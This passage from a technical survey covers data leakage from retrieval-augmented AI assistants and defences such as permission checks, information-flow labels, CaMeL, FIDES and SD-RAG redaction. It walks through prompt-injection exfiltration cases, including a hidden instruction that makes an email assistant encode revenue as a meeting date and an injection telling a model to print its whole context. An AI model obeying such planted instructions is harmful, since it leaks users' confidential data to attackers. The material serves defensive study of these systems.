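Espiritu and Cash did not test an AI assistant, so how far their results apply to one can only be inferred. It depends mainly on the assistant's search tool, because the attacks are strongest when the attacker can send arbitrary queries. The paper leaves applications that allow only fixed kinds of query to future work.

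A simple vector search should not have the scoring leak, because the similarity between a question and a chunk does not depend on any other chunk. Adding keyword search from Elasticsearch could bring the leak back. Post-filtering, unlike pre-filtering, can also leak information through the number of results. If the search always fetches five chunks and the salesman receives two, he can infer that the other three were forbidden. He might learn which offices have confidential documents about redundancies by asking about one office after another.

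A tool that lets the model write database queries comes closest to the PostgreSQL experiment, but a person timing the assistant's replies would probably learn nothing. The queries in the social security test averaged about 0.22 milliseconds each, including the network trip, while the hosted model in Arceo and Narsing's tests took three to seven seconds to answer. At three seconds per query, 40 queries would take two minutes, but 40 million would take almost four years. The risk is much greater if the assistant can run code with a database connection, because the code can send queries quickly and time them itself.

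An attacker could in principle use an injected instruction to have the assistant carry out the scoring attack. The customer who wrote the support ticket can already add text to the index, which the attack requires, but he cannot see the scores, so his instruction would have to make the assistant run the searches, interpret the scores and send him the result. It would usually be easier for him to request documents that the assistant's user can already read. A side channel becomes useful when the secret lies outside that user's permissions, for example when the attacker wants salary data and the person who opens his ticket is a warehouse clerk. Developers can make such attacks harder by offering fixed query types, leaving scores and timings out of tool results, and limiting the number of searches.

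### Graph searches that cross into forbidden documents

Some assistants combine vector search with a knowledge graph, which links documents to the people, companies and systems they mention. The application first finds relevant chunks, then follows links from the names in those chunks to related material. Suppose the salesman asks about a supplier. The search finds a contract he is allowed to read, and the application follows links from the contract to the supplier and from the supplier to a confidential legal memo. If the application checked permissions only during the vector search, the memo enters the model's context.

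*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often this happens. On an artificial collection of 1,000 documents belonging to four tenants, 95% of 500 queries brought at least one forbidden item into the context. The rate was 69.5% on 50,000 Enron emails and 8.5% on sections of annual reports from 20 companies. It was higher where documents had more names in common. These leaks occurred without an attacker planting anything. Vector search with a permission filter leaked nothing on any of the three collections.

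Thornton also reports that adding the graph increased leakage by a factor of 160 to 194 on the artificial collection. This ratio is partly arbitrary, because vector search alone leaked nothing and Thornton divided by 0.1 instead of zero. Multiplying the ratio by 0.1 gives about 16 to 19 forbidden items per query, in a context of roughly 110 items. The study counted the forbidden items that entered the context and did not test whether a model repeated them.

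Rechecking permissions at every step through the graph removed all measured leakage on all three collections, with negligible delay. Thornton reports that this held even with random errors in up to 5% of the labels. The check still depends on its labels, so Thornton assumes that the system assigns them and that the person uploading a document cannot choose them.

The measure may also miss some leakage. Thornton does not count shared names, such as a supplier's, as belonging to another tenant. The application gives the model each name together with up to three of its relationships. If one of those came from the legal memo, it could reveal the dispute even though the memo itself was withheld. This is an inference from the design, and Thornton did not report such a case. A safe implementation would check the source of each relationship as well as the documents at either end.

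*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied a different risk, which is how much of a graph an attacker can extract through the model's answers. A targeted attack on Enron emails produced leakage rates of 73.6% for entities and 74% for relationships, while ordinary RAG leaked a negligible amount of either. The researchers found no similar increase in targeted information on a healthcare dataset.

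### Text reconstructed from stored vectors

The vectors in an index can also expose text to anyone who obtains a copy of them. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, rejects developers' common assumption that a list of numbers hides the original words. Inversion programs such as Vec2Text guess the text, convert the guess into a vector, compare it with the stolen one and revise the guess to bring the two closer. Many indexes also store the text beside each vector, so a thief doesn't need inversion. Inversion matters most when the text is encrypted, kept elsewhere or already deleted.

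In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used Vec2Text on vectors taken directly from index files. From 98 Wikipedia biographies, they recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of locations. From 1,000 artificial patient records, they recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. They did not test passwords, but a random password may be similarly hard to recover because it is also an exact string that the program cannot infer from the surrounding words.

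The reconstructions were far from complete copies. On general Wikipedia articles, they scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. Text reconstructed from vectors that were almost entirely random noise still scored about 0.073, because fluent but generic text overlaps with the original by chance. The recovered names are stronger evidence of a leak, because in a control test on 200 random vectors, Vec2Text often produced names, but none matched a patient in the dataset.

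The standard attack was much weaker on real clinical notes, where it recovered almost nothing. The paper gives its baseline ROUGE-L score as 0.005 in some places and 0.009 in others. Liu and colleagues caution that a low score after adding a defence would mean little, because the attack barely worked without one. Training the program on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a different decoding method raised it to 0.232, although the 0.232 figure covers only the records the researchers retained. The weak baseline therefore does not show that clinical vectors are safe from a better-trained attacker.

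### Vectors that remain after deletion

Many vector databases use an HNSW index, a network in which each vector links to its near neighbours and a search moves from one to the next. Removing a vector can break the paths that searches follow, so the software often marks it as deleted and hides it from results, which is called soft deletion. If the company removes the salary file from its assistant, searches will stop returning it, but its vectors may remain on disk.

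Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 records in ChromaDB, deleted 500, and then recovered all 500 deleted vectors from the index files, almost unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function, so every vector stayed there too. Their evidence for Weaviate is indirect because they could not read its vectors, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

The attacker in these tests needed access to the storage, for example through a stolen backup or an administrator's account, so a permission check on searches would not help. Chakraborttii and colleagues also examined 50 deleted records whose names and places did not appear in the live data, to rule out that the recovered details came from similar records still in use. They recovered identifying details from nine of the 50.

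### What the remedies cost

The permission check at each graph step should be a priority in any assistant that uses a graph. It adds little overhead and stops a leak that ordinary questions can cause, whereas the other leaks require deliberate probing or access to stored files.

Separate indexes for each tenant remove the timing and scoring leaks between tenants, and a stolen index exposes only one tenant's vectors. They are costly to run and awkward for documents that tenants share, and a graph built across all of them would still need its own checks.

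For PostgreSQL, Espiritu and Cash propose an index sorted first by clinic and then by the value being searched, so that a doctor's query never touches another clinic's rows. The permission rule must also be written in a form that the query planner can use. The timing test did no better than chance when both changes were made, but still worked perfectly with either one alone. The method needs such an index for each protected column and slows searches across all clinics. It also requires a simple rule, so it would probably suit a tenant number better than a document shared among several overlapping groups.

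Hiding numerical scores takes fewer resources and removes the signal that the text search attack uses. Some information may still leak, because restricted documents could change the order of results when a query combines several words. A more complete remedy is to calculate word weights only from documents the user is allowed to read, and to restrict autocomplete in the same way. This takes more computation, and rankings may be worse for users who can read only a few documents.

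Encrypting vectors protects them against theft but makes them harder to search. Liu and colleagues cite a scheme that preserves the distances between vectors. It cut the BLEU score of reconstructed text, another measure of shared wording, from 83 to 12. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists heavy computation, delays and poor support for approximate search as obstacles to encrypted retrieval. The key also has to be stored separately. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested a secret rotation of the vectors, which reduced the reconstruction score to 0.073, but reversing the rotation with a stolen key restored it to 0.215. They also tested adding noise, but even the smallest amount they tried reduced recall among the top ten results to 55.8%.

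Rebuilding an index without the deleted vectors removes them from the new files. In the *Ghost Vectors* tests, a rebuild took 2.25 seconds, while encrypting 500 deleted vectors and destroying the key took 2.5 milliseconds. Encryption left unusable entries in the search network and reduced recall to 90.4%, so the index still needed a clean-up. The key must also be unrecoverable, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it on disk.

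Chakraborttii and colleagues compare the two methods unevenly. They give the rebuild a reconstruction score of 0.207, assuming a thief copied the index beforehand, but give key destruction a score of zero without that assumption. They acknowledge elsewhere that vectors copied before the encryption also remain readable, so a company has to delete old backups as well, whichever method it uses. A credential has a simpler remedy, since changing the database password makes every surviving copy of the old one useless.

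## Whose permissions should count when others will see the answer

When text in a customer's ticket causes a finance director's AI assistant to look up salaries, the permission check at retrieval passes because the director is allowed to read them. But any reply the assistant writes to the ticket will be read by the customer, who isn't allowed to see salaries.

In *Position* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the application should check the permissions of everyone involved before the model reads anything.

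### A revenue figure sent as a meeting date

Their main example is an email assistant that searches Alice's mailbox for background when it drafts her replies. Bob can send Alice email but can't read her mailbox. He writes to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message, for example in white text, telling the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose the matching day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

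Alice's review fails because the draft doesn't look confidential, and an output filter would have the same difficulty. Checking the incoming email isn't reliable either. Bhatt and colleagues point out that her manager might legitimately ask for the same revenue figure, so the harm depends on who will receive it. Some assistants also send replies without showing the user a draft.

A month has at most 31 days, so choosing a day and one of eight hourly slots gives up to 31 × 8 = 248 combinations, enough to convey any salary below 248,000 to the nearest thousand. The example shows that a careful reader can miss the leak, but Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often models follow such instructions, so it doesn't show how common the leak would be.

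Shared documents have the same weakness. Bob could hide an instruction in a report that he and Alice both edit. If Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it may draw on her private files, and Bob can read the result later.

### Permission for every reader

Bhatt and colleagues' rule is that content may enter the context only if every participant may read it. Let V be the set of people who will see the answer, including the user, and let D_v be the documents that person v may read. The application then searches only

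D_V = ⋂ D_v, taken over every v in V

which is the set of documents that all of them may read. If the user is the only reader, this is the ordinary retrieval rule. Adding a reader can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

Suppose the finance director asks the assistant to answer the customer's complaint about his invoice. The rule treats her documents as follows.

| Document | Director may read | Customer may read | May enter the context |
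|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice sent to the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published price list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal note on the billing error | Yes | No | No |
| Salary file | Yes | No | No |
| Wiki page containing the database password | Yes | No | No |

The rule also keeps the database password out of the reply, which an ordinary permission check does not do. In Bob's case, the revenue figure never reaches the model, so the model cannot encode it as a date or anything else. Bhatt and colleagues also apply the rule to fine-tuning, giving a model trained on private documents only to people who may read all of them. Microsoft uses a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

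*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar rule to an assistant's long-term memory, where a fact from one conversation can reappear in another. Each memory has a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The list for a summary of several memories includes only the people who are on all of their lists. The assistant uses a memory only if everyone in the current conversation is on its list. In a test on 10,000 synthetic histories, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, while a search without the rule exposed forbidden items in 82% of its contexts.

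The zero mostly confirms that the code implements the rule. The rise in recall is more informative, since a stricter filter might be expected to lower it. Recall@5 for permitted material was 0.30 higher with the rule because facts about other people no longer competed for the five places. Liu deliberately included such facts in the histories, so the gain could be smaller in a real mailbox.

### What the guarantee assumes

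Bhatt and colleagues describe their design as provably protecting confidentiality. The argument is sound, since a model can't reveal a document it never received, but like any permission check, the design depends on correct ACLs. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ACLs can change or contain mistakes.

The application also needs a complete list of readers. One email address may be a mailing list that includes contractors, and a new member of a chat channel may be able to read old messages. The engineer who asked how to restart the billing database was the only reader when the assistant answered. She later pasted the password into the contractor's channel, which no check at retrieval could have detected. Liu's system allows only public items when it can't identify the viewers, which handles uncertainty about current readers but not later forwarding.

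Tools create another gap. When the director asks for a summary of the ticket for herself, the application correctly treats her as the only reader. But the rule doesn't stop a planted instruction from making the model send a second message that emails the salaries to the customer.

One remedy is to count the ticket's author as a participant even when he won't receive the answer. Bhatt and colleagues define an active participant as any user involved in the interaction, which leaves unclear whether he counts. Including him would have much the same benefits and drawbacks as the rule David C cites, which lowers the assistant's privileges to the customer's. Alternatively, the application can recheck who will see the data whenever a tool sends it. The application must also check any text that remains from earlier turns.

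### What the assistant can no longer use

The internal note explains why the customer's invoice was wrong, so it is probably the most useful document for answering him, but the rule excludes it. When a stranger emails for the first time, the assistant may be able to use little more than the email itself and some public documents. Large internal audiences also reduce what the assistant can use. If five colleagues could each read a random half of the collection, only about 3% of it would be readable by all five (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Real colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that.

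Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if the user reviews the draft. The assistant may then ask her to consent to using a restricted document. An assistant that sends mail automatically must leave such documents out. The request could also alert the user to an attack. Alice might not question a meeting on 7 May, but she would probably wonder why the assistant needs a revenue report to arrange it.

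Frequent requests would weaken this protection, because repeated confirmation prompts can lead to fatigue (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Consent may also release more than the user intends. The director might approve the billing note so that the assistant can explain the error, forgetting that the note also gives the company's profit margin.

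### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets the assistant read a restricted document and limits where the results can go. The application attaches a label to each piece of data, listing who may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text derived from both. Before the assistant sends a message, a policy engine outside the model checks that

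R ⊆ L(x₁) ∩ … ∩ L(xₙ)

where R is the set of recipients, x₁ to xₙ are the pieces of data that went into the message, and L gives the permitted readers of each.

This applies the same permissions as Bhatt and colleagues' rule, but at a later stage. The director can read a private summary based on the internal accounts, and the engine intervenes only if the assistant tries to send that summary to the customer. ADEPT, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, handled classified files in much the same way.

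A second label records whether an outsider could have written the data. Costa and colleagues use it to require that only trusted information influences consequential actions, such as bank transfers. They note that reader labels alone don't stop an injection, because these labels limit only what it can disclose. An injected instruction could still make the assistant delete a file.

These labels spread quickly because anything in the context may influence a model's output, so the output has to inherit every label in the context. Once an ordinary assistant has read one ticket, its later decisions count as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from sending any mail.

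CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design to check plans before they run, CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Policy functions use those tags to allow or deny each tool call.

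Suppose the director asks CaMeL to summarise the ticket and send the summary to the head of sales. The privileged model writes a program that opens the ticket, passes it to the quarantined model and sends the result. An instruction in the ticket could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a search of the salary file, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the ticket.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, chooses each step as it runs. It stores untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents. If the next step depends on whether the ticket requests a refund, a quarantined model can read the ticket and answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but has little room to insert a new instruction in a single word.

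### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate tests. The injection counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues believed the benchmark had scored wrongly.

| System | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
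|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary planner | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks, even with the ordinary planner. FIDES recovered some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, completing about 8 percentage points more than the ordinary planner with the same checks. But average completion across the four groups still fell from about 84% without protection to about 50% with it. Some of this loss is intentional, because several banking tasks require the assistant to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

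With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary planner under the checks grew to 16 points. Better models should therefore reduce the number of tasks lost to the checks, although they still won't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

The zero also depends on how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear test of enforcement, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The company also has to work out who may read each item. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledged that people may have shared it more widely.

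Reports differ on how CaMeL affects task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system on the banking tasks and found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate. Those checks matter for confidentiality because a correct plan can still send private data to the wrong person. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant.

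### Could a hidden code get past the labels?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL would not stop Bob's attack, because his instruction wouldn't need to change the plan. A plan for replying to his email could properly include a mailbox search and a reply. They add that steganography, which hides information in innocent-looking content, can subvert CaMeL's policies, but they don't give an example of a policy that fails.

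The objection is convincing for policies that examine a message's wording, but weaker for reader labels, which depend on where data came from. In FIDES, a model's answer inherits the labels of everything the model read. The proposed date would therefore carry the revenue report's restrictions, and a policy that checked recipients would block sending it to Bob. This answers Bhatt and colleagues' meeting-date example if the labels are right and the policy has no exceptions, although Costa and colleagues didn't write it as a reply.

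FIDES supports an exception for values that can carry little information, such as a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. A day of the month is a choice from 31 values, so Bob's attack could work again if a developer let such values bypass the recipient check. Garby and colleagues note that Costa and colleagues left this exception switched off in their evaluation.

An assistant can also reveal information through its actions. Suppose it replies to Bob only if revenue exceeds $10 million. Even if the reply contains nothing confidential, Bob would learn from receiving it that revenue is above that amount. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing every such leak would block too many useful actions.

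Garby and colleagues found a related flaw in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when an instruction that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret instead makes the program skip that instruction, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. They also found that the tracking doesn't cover the code that reruns a blocked program. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit, and repeated runs can reveal more. Seventeen bits could identify any whole-number salary below 131,072. An outsider can't write CaMeL's program directly, so exploiting either flaw would require a program that already made a suitable decision based on the secret.

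The LLMbda language tracks labels through every operation and has machine-checked security proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an assistant written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Newer systems and their limits

Several later papers extend these ideas to more complicated assistants. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep using some tools after it has read untrusted text, but uses labels to restrict which calls it can make. *SPA* (2026) applies information-flow control to assistants that keep data between requests. It points out that detailed policies for individual tools can express more than simple labels, but the guarantee then depends on each policy being written correctly.

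Labels can also disappear when one assistant passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

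Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks for each model and setup. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work. They left the data policies off, so the tests measured protection against changed plans but not the recipient check that would stop Bob.

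On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL lowered their rate by less than one point more.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who obtain private data without injecting commands. In one attack, the outsider mixes real and invented records on a shared page and asks the assistant to tidy it. The outsider learns which records are real by seeing which ones the assistant refuses to delete. The paper's system, FLOWSEAL, labels private records by origin and checks every attempt to write or share. In the paper's tests, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

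FLOWSEAL still uses a model to compare a proposed message with the private records. A meeting date might pass that comparison because nothing in the date itself connects it to revenue. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from their threat model.

Bhatt and colleagues' rule is therefore safer for a reply to a known outsider, because the application doesn't have to track a secret through the model's output. Labels are more useful when the user wants a private answer or the assistant has several tools. An application can combine the two by searching only documents that all the known readers may see, then checking labels before any tool sends data to someone else.

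## Redacting retrieved text before the model reads it

Permission checks accept or reject whole chunks, but a chunk that a user is allowed to read can still contain a line the assistant should never repeat. For example, an engineer who asks how to restart the billing database needs the instructions on the wiki page, but doesn't need the assistant to quote the password included in them. Redaction can remove the password and leave the instructions.

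The answering model can't repeat text it never received, even if it follows a planted instruction. Permission filters work for the same reason, but redaction is less certain because the redactor has to recognise secrets in ordinary prose, while a filter only has to compare a user's groups with a list. The model may also be able to infer the redacted text from what remains.

### Before indexing or after retrieval

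An application that redacts documents before indexing them does so once, not on every query. Its index contains neither the redacted passwords nor vectors calculated from them, so a stolen backup reveals less. However, every user then searches the same redacted text. If the application removes salaries, it can't answer the finance director's questions about them. If the company adopts a stricter policy, it must also redact and embed the affected documents again, and the old vectors may stay on disk until it rebuilds the index.

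Redaction after retrieval applies only to the few chunks that a search returns. The application can use the current policy and choose rules to suit the user, for example by showing salary figures to the finance director but only job titles to a department head. In *SD-RAG*, Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) give two more reasons for redacting at this stage. Redacting everything in advance would waste work on rules that the company might withdraw before anyone retrieved the text. Some rules matter only when certain chunks appear together, for example when one chunk lists salaries by staff number and another matches staff numbers to names. The disadvantages are that every question takes longer to answer and the index still contains the unredacted text.

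*SoK* observes that when an application needs personal information to find the right chunk, protection may have to come after retrieval. For example, if an index replaced every name with PERSON, a search for Anna's invoice couldn't distinguish it from anyone else's.

But searching by name can also leak information, as Al Masoud and colleagues illustrate with police records. The policy hides the names of people who committed minor offences. A user who knows that the records mention only one John Doe asks what he did. The search finds the record by his name, the redactor removes the name, and the assistant replies that a man did not pay for his parking spot. The user can be fairly sure that the man was John Doe.

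A company can redact at both stages. No answer needs the database password, so the application can remove it before indexing. Names and salaries can stay searchable until the application has identified the user.

### Finding the sensitive parts

The redactors that need the least computing power use pattern rules. A regular expression, which describes the shape of a string, can find phone numbers and card numbers quickly and consistently. It can't recognise names in general, because they have no fixed shape. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) adds a rule for cases where the application has already identified the person whose data it is handling. For example, if a customer submitted a ticket while logged in, the application can look up the customer's details and remove them from the text.

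Named-entity recognition (NER) finds names without needing a list of them in advance. A trained model labels words in the text as people, places, organisations and so on. Its accuracy depends on its training data. For example, *PRvL* (2025) reports that an NER redactor trained on English performed poorly on Spanish. NER also labels words by type and doesn't detect whether they are secret, so it would label a company's name the same way in a press release and in a confidential merger plan.

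A company can instead give a language model its policy in writing. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested this on 514 texts, mostly corporate and government emails, with 187 policies. The policies ranged from keeping instructors' names private to protecting all strategic plans. The researchers listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn or infer from the texts and marked those whose disclosure would violate a policy. After redaction, another model judged which facts a reader could still infer.

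Masking removes sensitive words, while rewriting restates the text without the protected information. The table compares masking, rewriting once and rewriting twice. It shows the percentage of protected facts that each method removed and the percentage of other facts that it kept, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Removed by masking | Removed by one rewrite | Removed by two rewrites | Kept by masking | Kept by one rewrite | Kept by two rewrites |
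|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 72% | 77% | 80% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 63% | 81% | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 60% | 69% | 78% | 69% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 64% | 76% | 73% | 59% | 44% |

Masking left more than half of the protected facts recoverable with ten of the eleven models tested. Rewriting removed more of these facts but also much more of the harmless content. The broad policies probably explain part of the difference, since an email can reveal a confidential negotiation even if no single word in it does. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so current models may score higher.

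In *RedactionBench* (2026), the best systems were large models that could call tools, and they averaged 0.71 out of 1 on 200 documents. On 48 documents that people also redacted, such systems scored 0.81 and the people scored 0.77, so manual redaction isn't a perfect standard either.

Whoever runs the redactor receives the unredacted text. *PRvL* argues for open models partly because a company can run them on its own infrastructure instead of sending the secrets to another provider.

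### What to put in their place

A redactor can delete a detail, replace it with a general label such as PERSON, or invent a substitute. Numbered placeholders keep more of the meaning. If PERSON_1 approved an invoice and PERSON_2 disputed it, the model can follow the disagreement without knowing who they are. *Redacting Personal Data* describes a design in which the model provider and the application's logs receive only these placeholders, and the application can put the real values back into the finished answer.

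The application should make a separate permission check before it replaces placeholders with the original values. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the model include the placeholder SALARY_1 in a message to the customer, and the application would fill in the actual salary.

In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared several replacements for private information in 800 news articles, Enron emails and court cases. In one experiment, they redacted the documents before indexing, then asked GPT-4o mini to summarise each document and list the private information in it. A model scored how much of the original private information appeared in the list, from 0 to 100.

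| Replacement | News | Emails | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8 | 31 | 40 |
| Labels | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Invented values | 14 | 30 | 34 |

Labels scored worse than deletion even though both methods removed the same detected details. The scoring prompt probably explains part of the gap, because its instructions were to include placeholders when listing the private details in an answer. Invented values scored fairly well on leakage, but they changed the summaries of news articles more than the other two methods did. They can also mislead readers, who may not be able to tell an invented name from a real one. The test fetched each document directly, so it didn't measure how redaction affects search.

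### SD-RAG step by step

Al Masoud and colleagues' SD-RAG system redacts retrieved text according to rules written in ordinary language. Each rule, or constraint, specifies a category of sensitive information and how to hide it. For example, a constraint might require removing patients' names from medical records.

When the application builds its index, it converts each constraint into a vector and attaches it to the N chunks with the most similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the application retrieves chunks in the usual way, collects the constraints attached to them, ranks these and keeps the top K. It then joins the chunks into a single text and sends this text to a redaction model along with the constraints. The redacted context is

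C_r = LM_r(C, X)

where C is the retrieved text, X is the set of constraints and LM_r is the redaction model. The user's question is not among the inputs, so the user can't put instructions to the redactor in it. The answering model then receives the question and C_r, but never C.

This follows a general rule the researchers propose, which is that a prompt should not contain both unfiltered private data and unfiltered user input if its output goes directly to someone untrusted.

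The redactor has two modes. In extractive mode, the model lists the sensitive passages and the program replaces them with placeholders. The model checks the original text against one batch of constraints at a time, and the program makes all the replacements at the end. Al Masoud and colleagues found that this order caused fewer errors than inserting placeholders after each batch. In periphrastic mode, the model rewrites the text to satisfy one batch of constraints, then rewrites the result to satisfy the next.

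Matching constraints to chunks by similarity is a weak point. A row that reads "Anna, 84,000" may not closely resemble the sentence "hide employees' pay", and SD-RAG won't apply a constraint it didn't attach. The SD-RAG paper tested the ranking on 639 chunks and 120 constraints, attaching each constraint to 50 chunks. Each chunk had about nine constraints on average (120 × 50 / 639 ≈ 9.4), so a search that returned several chunks could collect more than K constraints. Keeping more constraints improved recall with every ranking method tested.

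The best method gave more weight to chunks that resembled the user's question. The question can therefore influence which constraints apply, even though the redactor never sees it. An attacker might word a question so that an important constraint falls outside the top K, although the study didn't test this. A company could avoid the problem by applying its most important constraints to every search.

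### How SD-RAG performed under attack

Al Masoud and colleagues generated 20 short synthetic articles with sensitive details, and questions that an assistant could answer without revealing those details. They compared SD-RAG with a baseline that put the constraints, the unredacted text and the question into one prompt. The tests used two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B, and a single handmade injection that told the model to ignore its instructions and output its whole context.

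The privacy score of an answer A is

P(A) = |R(A) ∩ S(A)| / |R(A)|

where R(A) is the set of constraints relevant to the answer and S(A) is the set it satisfies. The test checks this by looking for particular words. If a constraint protects doctors' names and "Dr. Smith" appears in the answer, the answer has broken that constraint. A description that identified Dr. Smith without naming him could go unnoticed.

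The completeness score uses a reference answer containing n safe facts, f₁ to fₙ:

C(A) = (1/n) Σ max sim(fᵢ, a), with the maximum taken over the facts a in the answer

Each expected fact therefore counts according to its similarity to the closest fact in the answer.

| Defence | Privacy, no attack | Privacy, attack | Completeness, no attack | Completeness, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
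| Periphrastic | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Extractive | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 58% in the privacy score. The 58% is in percentage points: under attack, extraction scored 0.78 and the baseline scored 0.20, so extraction's score was almost four times as high.

The baseline broke half of the relevant constraints even without an attack, so instructing a small model to keep secrets was already unreliable. Extraction broke 17% without an attack and 22% with one. The injection made the answering model print everything it had received, including details the redactor had missed. The remaining leaks therefore probably result more from small models' redaction errors than from the injection.

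The completeness scores are harder to interpret. Under attack, the model printed its context instead of answering the question, yet it still scored 0.58, almost as high as extraction's 0.60 on ordinary questions. The scale may therefore understate large differences in usefulness, and the fall from 0.69 to 0.60 could matter more than it appears.

The test used a separate index for each article, with an average of six constraints per article, so the matching step was relatively easy. It also used only one injection, so the exact scores may not apply to other attacks. The advantage over the baseline is easier to trust because the injection can't recover a detail that the redactor has already removed.

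SD-RAG needs at least two model calls for each answer instead of one. Extraction took longer than rewriting on average, partly because the program forced the model to return its findings in a fixed format.

Al Masoud and colleagues also tried adding summaries of related chunks to the index. Using only the summaries raised the privacy score of the periphrastic mode from 0.74 to 0.81 but lowered completeness from 0.64 to 0.53.

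### When the retrieved text attacks the redactor

SD-RAG assumes that the documents in its index are trustworthy. Al Masoud and colleagues consider this realistic for a small organisation where only trusted members can add documents. They acknowledge that a malicious chunk could disable the redaction if that assumption fails.

An assistant that indexes customers' tickets doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the finance director's question retrieves a ticket along with an internal note about another customer. SD-RAG joins the two before redacting them, so the redaction model reads the ticket's untrusted text alongside the details it is supposed to remove. An attacker could write in the ticket that the note contains nothing sensitive. Keeping the director's question out of the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the attack is in the retrieved documents.

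Researchers have studied attacks on stored documents much more than ways to protect them. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack papers focused mainly on tampering before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence papers focused mainly on that stage. Most of these attacks try to make the assistant give wrong answers, so the figures don't show how vulnerable redactors are. Al Masoud and colleagues didn't test a hostile chunk either.

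A developer could limit the damage by redacting each document in a separate call. The ticket could then disrupt only its own redaction, and its author already knows its contents. But the redactor could no longer apply rules that depend on several documents.

In extractive mode, a hostile ticket might make the model miss a detail or remove too much, but the program inserts only placeholders. In periphrastic mode, the model rewrites the whole text, so the ticket could also make it add false statements that would appear to come from a trusted document.

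### Redactors that can only mark text

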